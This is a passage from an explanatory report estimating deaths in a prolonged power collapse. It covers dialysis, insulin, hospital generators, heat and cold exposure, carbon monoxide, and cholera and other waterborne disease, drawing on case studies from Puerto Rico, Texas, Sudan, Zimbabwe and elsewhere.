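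Patients whose equipment stops working often go to a hospital. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found a significant increase in emergency calls and hospital visits in New York, partly because breathing devices had failed. The NYC Health Department reports that 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and that the share is nearly 17 percent in some neighborhoods. These figures include people who use devices such as nebulizers, which turn asthma medicine into a mist, and most of them can survive without the devices for a time.

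The Puerto Rican survey supports this. About 9.5 percent of households, or more than 300 in the sample, reported trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. Only 38 people in the whole sample died of any cause after the hurricane, so the great majority of people with this problem survived at least until the survey. Some may have borrowed a generator or left for a place with power. The survey would have missed users who lived alone and died.

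### Dialysis

About four million people worldwide whose kidneys have failed depend on dialysis to remove waste and excess fluid from their blood, including more than half a million in the United States. Most have hemodialysis at a clinic three times a week. Each session needs electricity, sterile supplies, trained staff and more than 100 liters of purified water, so a clinic with a generator but no water supply cannot treat anyone for long. Without treatment, potassium builds up until it stops the heart, or fluid fills the lungs.

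The best evidence on survival without dialysis comes from patients who chose to stop it. So and Li (2024), in *Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal*, studied 239 such patients in Australia. Those on hemodialysis lived a median of six days after their last session, and 13 percent were still alive after two weeks. A study of 259,343 dialysis patients, cited in the *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology*, found that those who stopped lived a median of seven days, and that 4.4 percent of them lived longer than 30 days.

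Many of these patients stopped dialysis because another illness was already killing them. In the Australian study, hemodialysis patients who stopped for psychosocial reasons lived a median of 8.5 days. Those who still produced urine also tended to live longer. Healthier patients caught in a blackout would probably survive longer than the median of six or seven days, but few would last more than a few weeks without dialysis. A clinic that could offer one or two sessions a week, instead of three, would keep many of them alive longer.

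Storms have often interrupted dialysis, usually with only a small rise in deaths. Hurricane Sandy closed 306 dialysis units in New York and New Jersey in October 2012, according to *Access to Care for VA Dialysis Patients During Superstorm Sandy*. About 59 percent of hemodialysis patients received an early session in the two days before the storm. Over 30 days, 1.83 percent of patients in the affected areas died, compared with 1.6 percent in the same month a year earlier. After Typhoon Morakot hit Taiwan in 2009, only eight of 1,264 dialysis patients in the affected areas missed sessions in the first month, according to *Maintaining Quality of Care among Dialysis Patients in Affected Areas*.

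Even in Puerto Rico, *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports no evidence that deaths among these patients rose after Hurricane Maria. Many left to get treatment elsewhere, and dialysis clinics may have been better prepared than the rest of the health system.

War has been much more dangerous for dialysis patients. At the Ayder Hospital in Ethiopia's Tigray region, 28 of 110 hemodialysis patients died in 2020, and 43 of 81 died in 2021, the first full year of the civil war. *Dialysis Service in the Embattled Tigray Region of Ethiopia* (Berhe, Ross and colleagues, 2022) attributes the increase to interrupted supplies and a lack of transport. A blockade kept patients from reaching dialysis units in the rest of the country. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, but the contrast with Puerto Rico is plausible. According to *Hemodialysis under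 fire*, Sudan had about 8,000 patients in care for kidney failure before war broke out in 2023, and fighting has since destroyed many centers and left others short of power and water.

Patients in Puerto Rico could fly to Florida because Florida still had electricity. If a whole country lost power for months, far fewer patients would have a working clinic within reach, and their death rate would probably be closer to Tigray's, or even higher.

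### Insulin

Between nine and ten million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, including about two million in the United States. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up sugar from the blood. Without injections, their blood usually becomes dangerously acidic within a day or two. Most would die within days, though people who still make a little insulin can survive for weeks or longer. Before doctors first used insulin in 1922, children with the disease usually died within a year or two of diagnosis, and only severe diets could prolong their lives.

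Most kinds of insulin last about four weeks without refrigeration if the room stays below about 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so spoiled insulin poses little danger to patients in a short blackout. In a long blackout, their survival depends on how much insulin they have at home, what pharmacies can still hand out, and whether factories elsewhere are working. Many patients have a supply for a few weeks or months, so their deaths would come later than those of dialysis patients.

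There is less direct evidence about insulin than about dialysis. Diabetes deaths in Puerto Rico rose by more than 100 after Hurricane Maria, compared with the year before, but that figure covers both type 1 and the much more common type 2. When insulin ran short in Japanese-occupied Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva Saxl, who had diabetes, and her husband Victor made their own from the pancreases of water buffalo. By most accounts it kept her and a few hundred other patients alive. They needed a laboratory, a medical textbook and a supply of animals, which a city in collapse might struggle to provide for thousands of patients.

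### What hospital generators cover

Hospitals in rich countries have generators that start within seconds of a power failure. They supply operating rooms, intensive care, emergency lighting, alarms and usually some elevators. Many do not supply the whole building, so a hospital may lose much of its air conditioning, laundry or scanning equipment and have to cancel routine surgery. Patients who are at home or who use a separate dialysis clinic benefit from the hospital's generator only if they can reach the hospital and it has room for them.

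Fuel determines how long this protection lasts. A one-megawatt diesel generator at full load burns about 270 liters an hour, or 6,500 liters a day, so it would use a large tanker truck's load every four or five days. American accreditation rules require hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside support but don't require them to store enough fuel for that time. A government that gave hospitals priority for diesel could keep many of them running much longer if the trucks and depots still worked.

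Generators sometimes fail too. During Hurricane Sandy, NYU Langone Medical Center in New York lost its backup power and had to evacuate more than 300 patients. Staff carried some of them down dark stairwells. All of the patients survived, because nearby hospitals had power and could admit them. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Memorial Medical Center went without power for days in extreme heat before rescuers had evacuated everyone. Searchers later recovered 45 bodies there.

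Nursing homes are often less well equipped than hospitals, and their residents are frail. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with those that did not. Residents of the homes that lost power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within seven days and 12 percent higher odds within 30. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 nursing homes reported losing power or water during the winter storm of February 2021. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* reports a difference in mortality of 0.13 percentage points, or about 13 additional deaths per 10,000 residents. The increases were modest, and most residents in both states survived.

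### An upper limit on early deaths

The number of patients who depend on power or insulin is a rough upper limit on how many of them could die early in a collapse. The table uses approximate American rates for a city of one million people. The figure for home ventilators is an assumption, about four times the European rate of the early 2000s.

| Group | People per million | How long most survive with no treatment |
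|---|---|---|
| Intensive care patients | 200 | Minutes to days |
| Home ventilator users | 300 | Minutes to months |
| Dialysis patients | 1,700 | One to a few weeks |
| Home oxygen users | 4,400 | Hours to years |
| People with type 1 diabetes | 6,000 | Days to weeks after insulin runs out |
| Total | 12,600 | |

If all of these people died, the city would lose 1.26 percent of its population. This upper limit is too high, because some people are counted in two groups and many oxygen users would live for months. The same share of the US population would be about 4.3 million people, more than die in the country in a normal year.

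The share would be smaller in most other countries, partly because fewer people there receive these treatments. About 14 million people worldwide are on dialysis or have type 1 diabetes. Even if every country had as many ventilator, oxygen and intensive care patients per person as the United States, the total would be about 54 million, less than 0.7 percent of humanity.

Deaths in Puerto Rico were far below this limit. At American rates, about 42,000 people there would have been in these groups. Its 2,975 excess deaths, which cover all causes and include people outside these groups, equal about 7 percent of that number. Relief flights, generators and evacuation kept most people in these groups alive.

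The limit leaves out people who would die more slowly without medicine, such as transplant recipients, whose bodies would reject their organs, and many people with heart failure or epilepsy. It also leaves out older people who need no machine, like many of those who died in New York. Adding these groups would raise the total by at most several percentage points in the first months.

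## Heat and cold when heating and cooling stop

Far more people depend on heating or air conditioning than on medical machines. Each faces a much smaller risk when the power fails, and that risk depends on the weather.

### How heat and cold kill

In hot air, the body cools itself by sending more blood to the skin and by sweating. Once the air is hotter than the skin, at about 95 degrees Fahrenheit, the body can lose heat only by evaporating sweat, which is slower in humid air. If core temperature rises above about 104 degrees, the brain and other organs begin to fail. This is heatstroke, and it can kill within hours. Heat also kills by straining a weak heart, which has to pump harder while dehydration reduces the volume of blood. *Heatwave Events and Mortality Outcomes in Memphis, Tennessee* identifies poverty and social isolation as likely to make people more vulnerable. Someone who lives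 alone may become confused from the heat with nobody there to notice.

Cold kills directly through hypothermia, when the core temperature falls below 95 degrees Fahrenheit. It also raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels and makes blood clot more easily. *How does cold weather affect health* (2026), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), describes heart attacks, strokes and respiratory infections that follow cold weather by days or weeks, and notes that death certificates rarely attribute the resulting deaths to cold. UKHSA found that deaths in England peak about five days after cold weather and stay high for up to nine. The risk rises steeply with age, especially from 85. Infants and people with heart, lung or kidney disease are also vulnerable to heat and cold.

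Many people die of cold even when the power is on. Social Care Today's *First report on deaths related to cold weather in England* (2026) gives 2,544 deaths over three cold episodes in the winter of 2024–25. Of these, 1,630 occurred over six days in January, a rate of about 28 per million people.

### How fast a home heats up or cools down

Most gas and oil heating needs electricity and stops in a blackout, but wood stoves and some older gas heaters keep working.

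Without heating, a home cools toward the outdoor temperature, quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple approximation is:

Indoor temperature = outdoor temperature + starting difference × 0.5^(hours ÷ half-life)

A home's half-life is the time it takes for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature to halve once the heating stops. If it is 70°F indoors and 20°F outdoors, a leaky house with a half-life of 16 hours falls to 45°F after 16 hours and to about 22°F after three days. A well-insulated house with a half-life of 70 hours is still at about 45°F after three days. Sunlight and body heat would make both somewhat warmer.

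Some homes stay warm much longer than others when the power fails. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported the death of a 60-year-old man in Abilene whose wife said they had been without power for three days. Firefighters said the house felt as cold inside as outside. According to ACEEE (2021), an American energy-efficiency organization, some particularly well-sealed homes in Maine were still as warm as 58°F after more than four days without power following an ice storm. Urban Green Council's *Baby, It's Cold Inside* (2014) modeled six types of New York housing and concluded that only some existing buildings could hold their temperature without power.

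Homes can also heat up within hours. In an interview published by the thermostat maker ecobee, *How to protect at risk communities during power outages*, a building researcher said some newer, better-insulated homes took four to five hours to reach 80°F. Older homes warmed faster. Sunlight through windows can make a closed apartment hotter than the street. Opening the windows at night helps if the air outside is cooler.

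### A simulation of three American cities

Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated a severe past heat wave, five days long, in each of Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with and without electricity. In the blackout version, every home loses power for 48 hours. Power then returns over 72 hours, starting with the homes closest to substations.

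A weather model supplied outdoor temperatures, and a building model supplied temperatures inside houses and apartment blocks. The team placed more than 2.5 million simulated residents in homes and gave them daily routines from a national survey. They then estimated the temperature each person would experience every hour.

Estimating deaths from those temperatures was harder, because earlier research had linked deaths to outdoor temperatures at weather stations. The team therefore calculated the outdoor temperature that would normally go with the heat each person experienced in the blackout, and used the risk of death at that temperature.

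| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 420,000 | 714,000 | 1.45 million |
| Outdoor temperature range (°F) | 77–97 | 72–95 | 90–113 |
| Homes with central air conditioning | 94% | 53% | 99% |
| Average rise in experienced temperature without power (°F) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Heat deaths with power | 2 | 107 | 19 |
| Heat deaths without power | 6 | 221 | 13,250 |

Phoenix is much hotter than the other two cities and stays hot at night. Nearly everyone there has air conditioning, so a blackout increases their exposure to heat more. Many Detroit homes have no central air conditioning, which helps explain why the simulated heat wave killed 107 people there even with the power on.

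The cities also differ in how strongly past deaths rose with temperature. For each additional degree Celsius, the study used an increase in deaths of about 1 percent in Atlanta, 5 to 6 percent in Phoenix and 12 percent in Detroit. Atlanta's low toll depends partly on the 1 percent figure. Its four additional deaths come to about 10 per million people, close to Anderson and Bell's estimate for New York's shorter blackout in 2003.

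The Phoenix figure of 13,250 deaths is much less reliable. It is nearly 90 times the roughly 150 deaths that a city that size has in an ordinary five days. If deaths rise by 5.5 percent per degree and everyone faces the same increase, a toll that high would require outdoor temperatures about 80 degrees Celsius above the point where the risk begins to climb, which is far hotter than any city has ever been.

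The likely cause is the conversion from indoor to outdoor temperature. When almost everyone has air conditioning, a hotter day outside barely changes the temperature people experience. The conversion therefore equates a hot living room in a blackout with an impossibly hot day outside. The result shows that a long summer blackout in Phoenix would be very dangerous, but 13,250 should not be read as a forecast.

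Stone and colleagues compared their estimate with deaths among homeless people around Phoenix in 2021, when heat killed about 130 of roughly 8,200, or 1.6 percent. The simulated death rate was 0.9 percent. However, the homeless people died over a whole warm season, while the simulation covers deaths over five days. Homeless people could also look for shade or an air-conditioned building, but the simulation keeps residents at home.

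The estimates for all three cities are probably too high because the simulation assumes that residents open windows when this would cool the room but never leave, and it includes no evacuations or generator-powered cooling centers. Existing cooling centers could hold less than 1 or 2 percent of residents, so they alone would not change the estimates much.

Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. The estimates use risks from years when hospitals had electricity and could treat heatstroke. In the Phoenix simulation, more than 800,000 people need emergency care in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds. The simulation also leaves out water supply failure, which would make it much harder for people to keep sweating.

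### The outage near Tokyo

A typhoon struck the area around Tokyo on September 9, 2019, and cut off power in warm weather. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues, 2024) covers 136 fire-service districts, 46 of which lost power, in seven prefectures. It compares affected and unaffected districts in the same prefecture, before and after the storm.

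Ambulance trips for heat illness doubled in the affected districts and stayed high for six days. Deaths from all causes rose by 11 percent (interval 2 to 22 percent) in the first three days, then returned to normal.

The team also examined whether heat was more deadly where electricity use had fallen further. When use fell by 20 percent, the effect of heat on ambulance trips was 2.3 times normal. Its effect on deaths was 0.95 times normal (interval 0.75 to 1.22), so the study found no sign that losing power made heat more deadly. The short rise in deaths may have had other causes, such as the storm itself or failed medical equipment. In Chiba, the worst-affected prefecture, officials registered nine disaster-related deaths, including that of a person whose home oxygen machine had stopped.

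Weather probably explains much of the difference from the simulation. The affected districts averaged 83 degrees over the day of the typhoon, cooler than Phoenix's average overnight low in the simulated heat wave. The simulation predicts few additional deaths in Atlanta, whose heat wave was closer to conditions in Japan. The typhoon also came in September, after people had had a summer to get used to the heat.

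Most districts kept their power, and ambulances took people with heat illness to working hospitals, which may be why illness rose so much more than deaths.

The Japanese study could also have missed some deaths, because it measured whole districts. If a tenth of a district's homes lost power and deaths in those homes rose by half, deaths in the district would rise by only 5 percent, too little for the study to distinguish from chance.

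Even with the power on, weather alone predicts heat deaths poorly. *Heat Waves in the United States*, which covers 43 communities, could not fully explain the extreme death toll in Chicago and Milwaukee in July 1995 by the heat wave's intensity, length or timing, and suggested that social factors might have contributed.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021 record cold overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and millions of people lost electricity, many for days. Austin stayed below freezing for 144 hours, according to Hinson (2022). Frozen pipes burst, and 14 million people were told to boil their water.

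The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 people died of extreme cold, and that 125 of those who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. Another 25 died because an existing illness worsened, for example when they lost dialysis or oxygen. Road accidents killed 22, carbon monoxide 19 and fires 10.

The state health department counted a death only when a medical certifier had confirmed its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). Most heart attacks in cold homes would not meet that standard.

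BuzzFeed News (2021) instead compared all deaths in the state with the number expected from 2015 to 2019, and subtracted those doctors had attributed to COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending February 20, with an interval of 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised on the analysis, later put the excess at 814, which he called "very, very preliminary," according to KUT (2022).

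High Plains Public Radio's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) reports the state's reply that its own number is a count, while Karlinsky's is a statistical exercise. That is true, but the state's count is probably too low, as Puerto Rico's was. Any COVID-19 deaths that doctors had missed would inflate the excess-death estimates, while covering only a single week would leave out many deaths that came several days after the cold.

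The effect of the blackout is harder to separate from that of the cold. BuzzFeed's estimate comes to about 24 deaths per million people in Texas, slightly fewer per million than England had during six cold days with the power on. The comparison is rough because the populations and methods differ, but it shows that a cold spell can kill on this scale without a blackout. Karlinsky argued that the outage caused most of the Texas deaths, because neighboring states also had bad weather but kept their power and had no similar rise in deaths. This is good evidence, although weekly death counts in smaller states vary more by chance.

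*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* reports that weekly mortality was 0.60 percentage points higher in nursing homes that lost both power and water, but not significantly higher in homes that lost only one.

### Carbon monoxide

People who lose their heating often burn fuel or run engines too close to where they sleep. Fuel that burns with too little air produces carbon monoxide, a gas with no color or smell that stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen. Nineteen Texans died of it while trying to heat their homes or cars, according to WGCU (2022).

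During a 2009 ice storm in Kentucky, emergency departments recorded 202 visits for carbon monoxide poisoning, compared with 11 in the same period a year earlier, according to *US Emergency Department Use and Operations Amid Natural Disasters*. *Assessing health impacts of the December 2013 Ice storm in Ontario, Canada* found 98 cases in Toronto and one in Ottawa, which had no ice storm or major outage. Toronto had no more than seven cases in the same period of any of the previous five years.

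*Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health* cites a study of disasters in which generators caused 83 percent of fatal carbon monoxide poisonings. Other causes included heaters, stoves and grills. In a very long outage, generators would run out of fuel, and more of the danger would come from burning charcoal and wood. Using battery-powered alarms and running generators outdoors prevents most of these deaths. Officials can advise people to do both by radio, leaflet or loudspeaker when phones are down.

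### Why season and adaptation limit these deaths

Heat and cold kill only in dangerous weather, which most places have for a few weeks or months a year. About four in ten people live in the tropics, where freezing weather is rare outside the mountains. The first severe spell of heat or cold kills many of the frailest people, so an equally severe one later would probably kill fewer.

If about 10 million people lost power in Texas, the estimated 702 deaths come to roughly 70 per million in a week. At that rate, 1,400 people per million, or 0.14 percent, would die over a 20-week winter. At ten times that rate, 1.4 percent would die. The Texas rate would be much too low for people in a country like Finland who stayed in unheated apartments all winter, so their survival would depend on finding another source of heat.

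The simplest response is to share a room. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, so four people in a small room with blankets over the windows produce as much heat as a small heater. Warm clothing and bedding help more, because they keep heat next to the body. Households with a wood stove can take in neighbors, but most city apartments have no chimney, and a city that turned to wood would soon run short of dry fuel and have more house fires.

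People also leave unheated homes. Hundreds went to heated shelters after the Maine ice storm, and Ukrainian cities have opened heated public rooms during winter blackouts. *Evaluating the Impact of Power Outages on Occupancy Patterns* notes that long outages may lead people to buy generators and fuel or go elsewhere. Evacuating a very large city is much harder. In *Leaks and Lives*, Leigh, Kleinberg and colleagues judged it impractical for New York, where shelters could not hold everyone either. If a whole country lost power, people might have to travel far on little fuel to find a warm building.

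In hot weather, people can rest in basements or shade, wet their skin and clothes, and sleep outdoors. They need a lot of water, since a person can lose more than a quart of sweat an hour in extreme heat. In the simulated Phoenix blackout, installing reflective roofs on every building beforehand reduced deaths by 66 percent, and planting more street trees reduced them by 27 percent.

Without power or reliable water, Phoenix would be among the hardest places to stay, because its temperature exceeds 100°F on about 110 days in a typical year. It had only about 65,000 residents in 1940, before most homes had air conditioning. Most of its present population would have to leave for the summer.

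## Disease when water treatment and sewage systems stop

Someone who drinks nothing usually dies within about three days in hot weather and within a week or so in cool weather. Few of the people whose taps ran dry would die of thirst, because most would drink from the nearest river, pond or shallow well. Infection would then be the larger danger.

### From low pressure to unsafe water

When pumps lose power, pressure in the pipes falls before the taps run dry. American utilities generally tell customers to boil their water once pressure drops below about 20 pounds per square inch, roughly half the normal level. Treatment stops too, so a utility that restarts a few pumps with a generator may send out untreated water.

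Many homes have a reserve of water that would last longer than the supply in the water towers. A typical American water heater holds about 150 liters, enough for four people to drink three liters a day each for twelve days. Flushing a toilet takes about six liters, too much for this reserve, so people in apartments would have to use buckets or go outdoors. Meanwhile, sewage pumping stations would overflow into the streets and rivers where people had begun to collect water.

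A city of one million needs three million liters of water a day for drinking alone, or 150 loads in tankers that carry 20,000 liters each. At 15 liters a person, a common humanitarian minimum that includes cooking and washing, it needs 750 loads. A country could truck this much water to one city, but not to all its cities at once. Most cities are near fresh water that people can reach on foot, but cities in the Persian Gulf that rely on desalination plants are not, and their residents would have to leave within days.

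Epidemics kill more slowly than thirst because infection has to pass from person to person. Symptoms of cholera appear 12 hours to five days after infection (World Health Organization, *Cholera* fact sheet, 2026). Suppose that ten people in a city carry the disease, that each infects 2.5 others, and that each round of infection takes five days. After ten days, the latest round has about 60 new infections, which a health department might miss. After 30 days, it has about 2,400.

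In February 2025, during Sudan's civil war, a missile damaged the main power plant in Rabak. Water pumps stopped, and people bought unsafe water from donkey carts. UNICEF's *The fight against Cholera in Sudan* (2025) reports 2,700 cholera cases and 65 deaths in the surrounding state between January 1 and February 24, and attributes the outbreak to the power cut. The count begins weeks before the strike, so the disease may already have been spreading.

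A paramilitary force shelled three power stations in Khartoum on May 14, 2025. Six days later, residents were taking water from shallow wells and the Nile, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan reports surge in cholera cases amid Khartoum water crisis* (2025). Reported cholera cases rose from 90 a day to 815, according to DevelopmentAid's *Over 1 million children at risk as cholera spreads* (2025). Here too the outage worsened an existing outbreak. Doctors Without Borders' *Sudan* (2025) dates the first of thousands of suspected cases to mid-April.

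Damage to power supplies also cut off water in Iraq in 1991 and in Gaza. But where nobody carries cholera, an outbreak can start only if someone brings it in. Haiti had recorded no cholera for about a century until 2010, when sewage from a United Nations peacekeepers' camp contaminated a river. The epidemic that followed killed nearly 10,000 people.

### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Epidemiologists can estimate the toll of an outbreak with one multiplication:

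Deaths = population × share who fall ill × case fatality rate

The Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC), a partnership that WHO hosts, gives figures for each term. GTFCC's *Cholera outbreak response field manual* (2024) advises planners to expect 0.1 to 2 percent of people to fall ill in rural areas and 1 to 5 percent in crowded ones. It puts the case fatality rate at 30 to 50 percent without treatment and below 1 percent with prompt treatment. In a city of one million:

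| Share who fall ill | Cases | Deaths with prompt treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Under 100 | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | Under 200 | 6,000–10,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | Under 500 | 15,000–25,000 |

Treatment makes such a large difference because cholera kills by dehydration. Patients can lose a liter of fluid an hour, but those who replace the water and salts fast enough usually survive until the infection passes.

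GTFCC estimates that about 20 percent of infected people develop watery diarrhea, and that about 20 percent of those develop the severe form. Most people with diarrhea recover without help, so a fatality rate of 30 to 50 percent cannot apply to all of them. It fits the cases that doctors record in an untreated epidemic, which are mostly severe.

Hamburg's 1892 cholera epidemic is a good check on the table because the city piped unfiltered river water to its residents and doctors had no effective treatment. Hamburg recorded about 17,000 cases and 8,600 deaths among some 640,000 people. About 2.7 percent of the population fell ill and 1.3 percent died, which was half of those who fell ill. Neighboring Altona, which filtered water from the same river, lost about 0.2 percent of its population.

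If every city and village in the world suffered as Hamburg did, about 100 million people would die. Cholera would have to reach them all, and it might spread slowly if people could not travel far. On the other hand, GTFCC's proportions come largely from places where many people have some immunity from earlier infections. Most unexposed volunteers who swallowed large doses in experiments fell ill. Dysentery and typhoid spread by the same routes, and a city without sanitation could have several epidemics in a year.

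### Milwaukee, Zimbabwe and Yemen

In the spring of 1993, the American city of Milwaukee had electricity, money and a modern water system, but one of its two treatment plants failed to remove a parasite called *Cryptosporidium* from lake water. The parasite survives ordinary doses of chlorine, so filters are the main defense against it. On April 7, about two weeks after the plant's water began to turn cloudy, the city told people to boil their water.

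In a telephone survey, 26 percent of household members were reported to have had watery diarrhea during March and April. Researchers applied that rate to the area's 1.6 million people, subtracted the number who would normally have been ill, and estimated 403,000 cases. Other researchers later argued that such surveys greatly exaggerate outbreaks because people misremember when they were ill. In the two years after the outbreak, death certificates attributed 54 deaths to the parasite, about 85 percent of them among people with AIDS. Even if the true number of cases were a tenth of the estimate, the case fatality rate would be little more than 0.1 percent.

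Zimbabwe's cholera epidemic of 2008–09 followed years of economic collapse. The state water authority lacked money for repairs and chemicals, and in December 2008 it stopped pumping water to most of Harare because it had run out of a purification chemical. Ahmed, Bardhan and colleagues (2011) report 95,531 suspected cases and 4,282 deaths, a case fatality rate of 4.5 percent, in *The 2008 Cholera Epidemic in Zimbabwe*.

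A team visited 18 treatment centers and tested water in Harare. All five samples showed fecal contamination, and the tap water contained 0.06 milligrams of chlorine per liter, when it should have had at least 0.2. Of 93 patients the team assessed, 35 had been drinking tap water. Having a working tap therefore did not protect people, and it may have been worse than having none if it persuaded them that they did not need to boil their water.

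More than two-thirds of the deaths occurred in places without access to treatment. Over 60 percent of the 93 patients had traveled more than five kilometers to a treatment center, and only 30 had drunk a rehydration solution at home. Many doctors and nurses had left the country, and staff in the centers too often gave intravenous fluid to patients who could have taken fluids by mouth. Cases and deaths fell after the team trained local staff, but the researchers did not measure whether the training caused the decline.

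Harare had another outbreak in 2018, with 9,755 cases and 46 deaths, according to *A stitch in time*. The case fatality rate was about 0.5 percent, a ninth of the national rate ten years earlier. The water system was still poor, but Zimbabwe's economy was no longer collapsing and patients in the capital could reach a clinic.

Yemen had by far the most cases. Cholera broke out in October 2016, during a war that had damaged water systems and left many public employees without pay. In April 2017 the sewage works in Sanaa, the capital, stopped for lack of power, and a much larger wave began later that month. By 2021 the country had counted about 2.5 million suspected cases, roughly one for every twelve inhabitants, and about 4,000 deaths. The case fatality rate was only 0.16 percent, even though Yemen is one of the poorest countries in the world.

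### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

WHO recorded 451,499 cholera cases and 7,870 deaths in 2025, the most deaths since 1999. WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of cholera, epidemiological update #33* (2026) gives 614,828 cases and 7,598 deaths for almost the same period. The higher case count probably includes more patients with watery diarrhea who had no laboratory test. Rambler's *ВОЗ опубликовала статистику заболеваний холерой* (2025), a Russian report of WHO figures, lists 145,907 cases in Afghanistan by late October. Yet Afghanistan is not among the seven countries that, according to allAfrica (2026), had about 90 percent of the cases in WHO's annual total.

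Cholera deaths fell in 2026. The Straits Times' *Cholera killed more than 3,000 in 2026* (2026) reports more than 3,000 deaths in the first nine months, nearly nine in ten of them in Africa. These figures are probably far too low, since WHO cites an estimate of 21,000 to 143,000 cholera deaths in a normal year.

| Outbreak | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Deaths per 100 cases | Deaths per million people |
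|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, 1993 | 403,000 | 54 | 0.01 | 34 |
| Zimbabwe, 2008–09 | 95,531 | 4,282 | 4.5 | 330 |
| Yemen, 2016–21 | 2.5 million | 4,000 | 0.16 | 130 |
| Harare, 2018 | 9,755 | 46 | 0.5 | 31 |
| Sudan, January–October 2025 | 71,692 | 1,704 | 2.4 | 34 |

### Why death rates differ so widely

Some of the variation in fatality rates comes from how cases and deaths are counted. Yemen's suspected cases included many people with ordinary diarrhea, which lowers the apparent fatality rate, and families there must have buried many people whom no clinic had seen. Sudan's health ministry reported 2,700 infections and 172 deaths in one week of May 2025, a fatality rate of 6.4 percent, according to TRT World's *Sudan’s cholera crisis deepens amid war and infrastructure collapse* (2025). If there had been 815 cases a day that week, the same number of deaths would give a rate of 3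 percent.

Much of the rest depends on whether patients get fluids in time. allAfrica reported that the worldwide fatality rate in 2025 was below 1 percent in health facilities and 1.7 percent across all reported cases. Even if all 451,499 patients had reached a facility, no more than about 4,500 would have died there at that rate, so at least 3,300 of the 7,870 deaths must have happened elsewhere. Yemen's low rate is probably partly due to the hundreds of treatment centers that aid agencies helped to run.

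A fast outbreak in a crowded place can overwhelm treatment even when help is on its way. In July 1994, between 500,000 and 800,000 Rwandan refugees crossed into Goma, then in Zaire, and settled on volcanic rock too hard for wells or latrines. Bradol and Vidal report 58,000 cholera cases and 4,200 deaths, with a fatality rate of 22 percent in the first three days. Epidemiologists who worked there estimated that nearly 50,000 refugees, or 6 to 10 percent of them, died from all causes in the first month, mostly from cholera and then dysentery. That is at least four times the share of people who died of cholera in Hamburg. Many of the refugees were already exhausted, and hunger makes people more likely to die of diarrhea.

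### What American cities gained from clean water

American cities got clean water at different times, so researchers can compare death rates before and after each city improved its supply. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller did this for 13 cities between 1900 and 1936. In 2005 they estimated that filtering and chlorinating water explained 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and an even larger share of the fall in infant deaths. Their estimate suggests that losing clean water would be very deadly.

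Anderson, Charles and Rees found much smaller effects in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (2022). They tested several measures against one another in 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, including filtration, chlorination, sewage treatment and rules for clean milk. Cities often introduced several of these within a few years, so studying water treatment alone can overstate its effect. Filtration cut infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent, and none of the other measures appeared to contribute to the decline.

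In a research brief, Anderson, Charles and Rees also report that 79 of 410 counts of infant deaths in the earlier data were wrong, and that correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. In a reply also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) acknowledged mistakes and accepted that the effect on infants was smaller. But they still attributed 38 percent of the decline in total mortality to clean water, close to their original estimate. They said much of the remaining disagreement came from how each team treated years when a city had clean water for only part of the year, and from which population figures each team used. Neither team had ideal population data, and the dispute over total mortality remains open.

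The national death rate fell from about 17 per 1,000 people in 1900 to 11 in 1940. If clean water explained 38 percent of a fall that size, losing it would add about 2,300 deaths a year in a city of one million. On the smaller estimate, filtration would save about 130 infants a year in such a city, assuming 11,000 births a year and the infant mortality of the early 1900s. Filtration also greatly reduced typhoid, which killed about 300 people a year in a city that size in 1900. On either estimate, the added deaths are less than 0.3 percent of the population a year.

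A collapse would probably be worse than this, because the American studies measure changes in water quality in cities where taps and sewers still worked. People without running water cannot easily wash their hands, and they draw from sources that no utility would have used in 1900. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of the three economists' work, also reports that filtration had little effect on children's diarrhea deaths in summer. The economists infer that summer diarrhea spread through food or contact between people, and both kinds of spread would also increase if refrigerators and taps stopped working.

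Households can partly make up for unsafe water by boiling or disinfecting it. Chlorination had no visible effect on deaths among White infants but cut deaths among Black infants by 9 percent. One explanation the economists offer is that Black families could less often afford to treat their own water, so they gained more when the city did it.

### Which protections need industry

Boiling kills all the common waterborne microbes, including Cryptosporidium, the parasite that survived chlorination in Milwaukee. One minute at a rolling boil is enough at low altitude. Heating a liter of water from room temperature to boiling takes about 335 kilojoules, or 140 grams of dry wood on a stove that wastes 85 percent of the heat. At three liters a day each, one million people would need about 420 tonnes of wood daily, and many open fires waste even more heat. Rural households could boil their water far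 more easily than people in apartment blocks.

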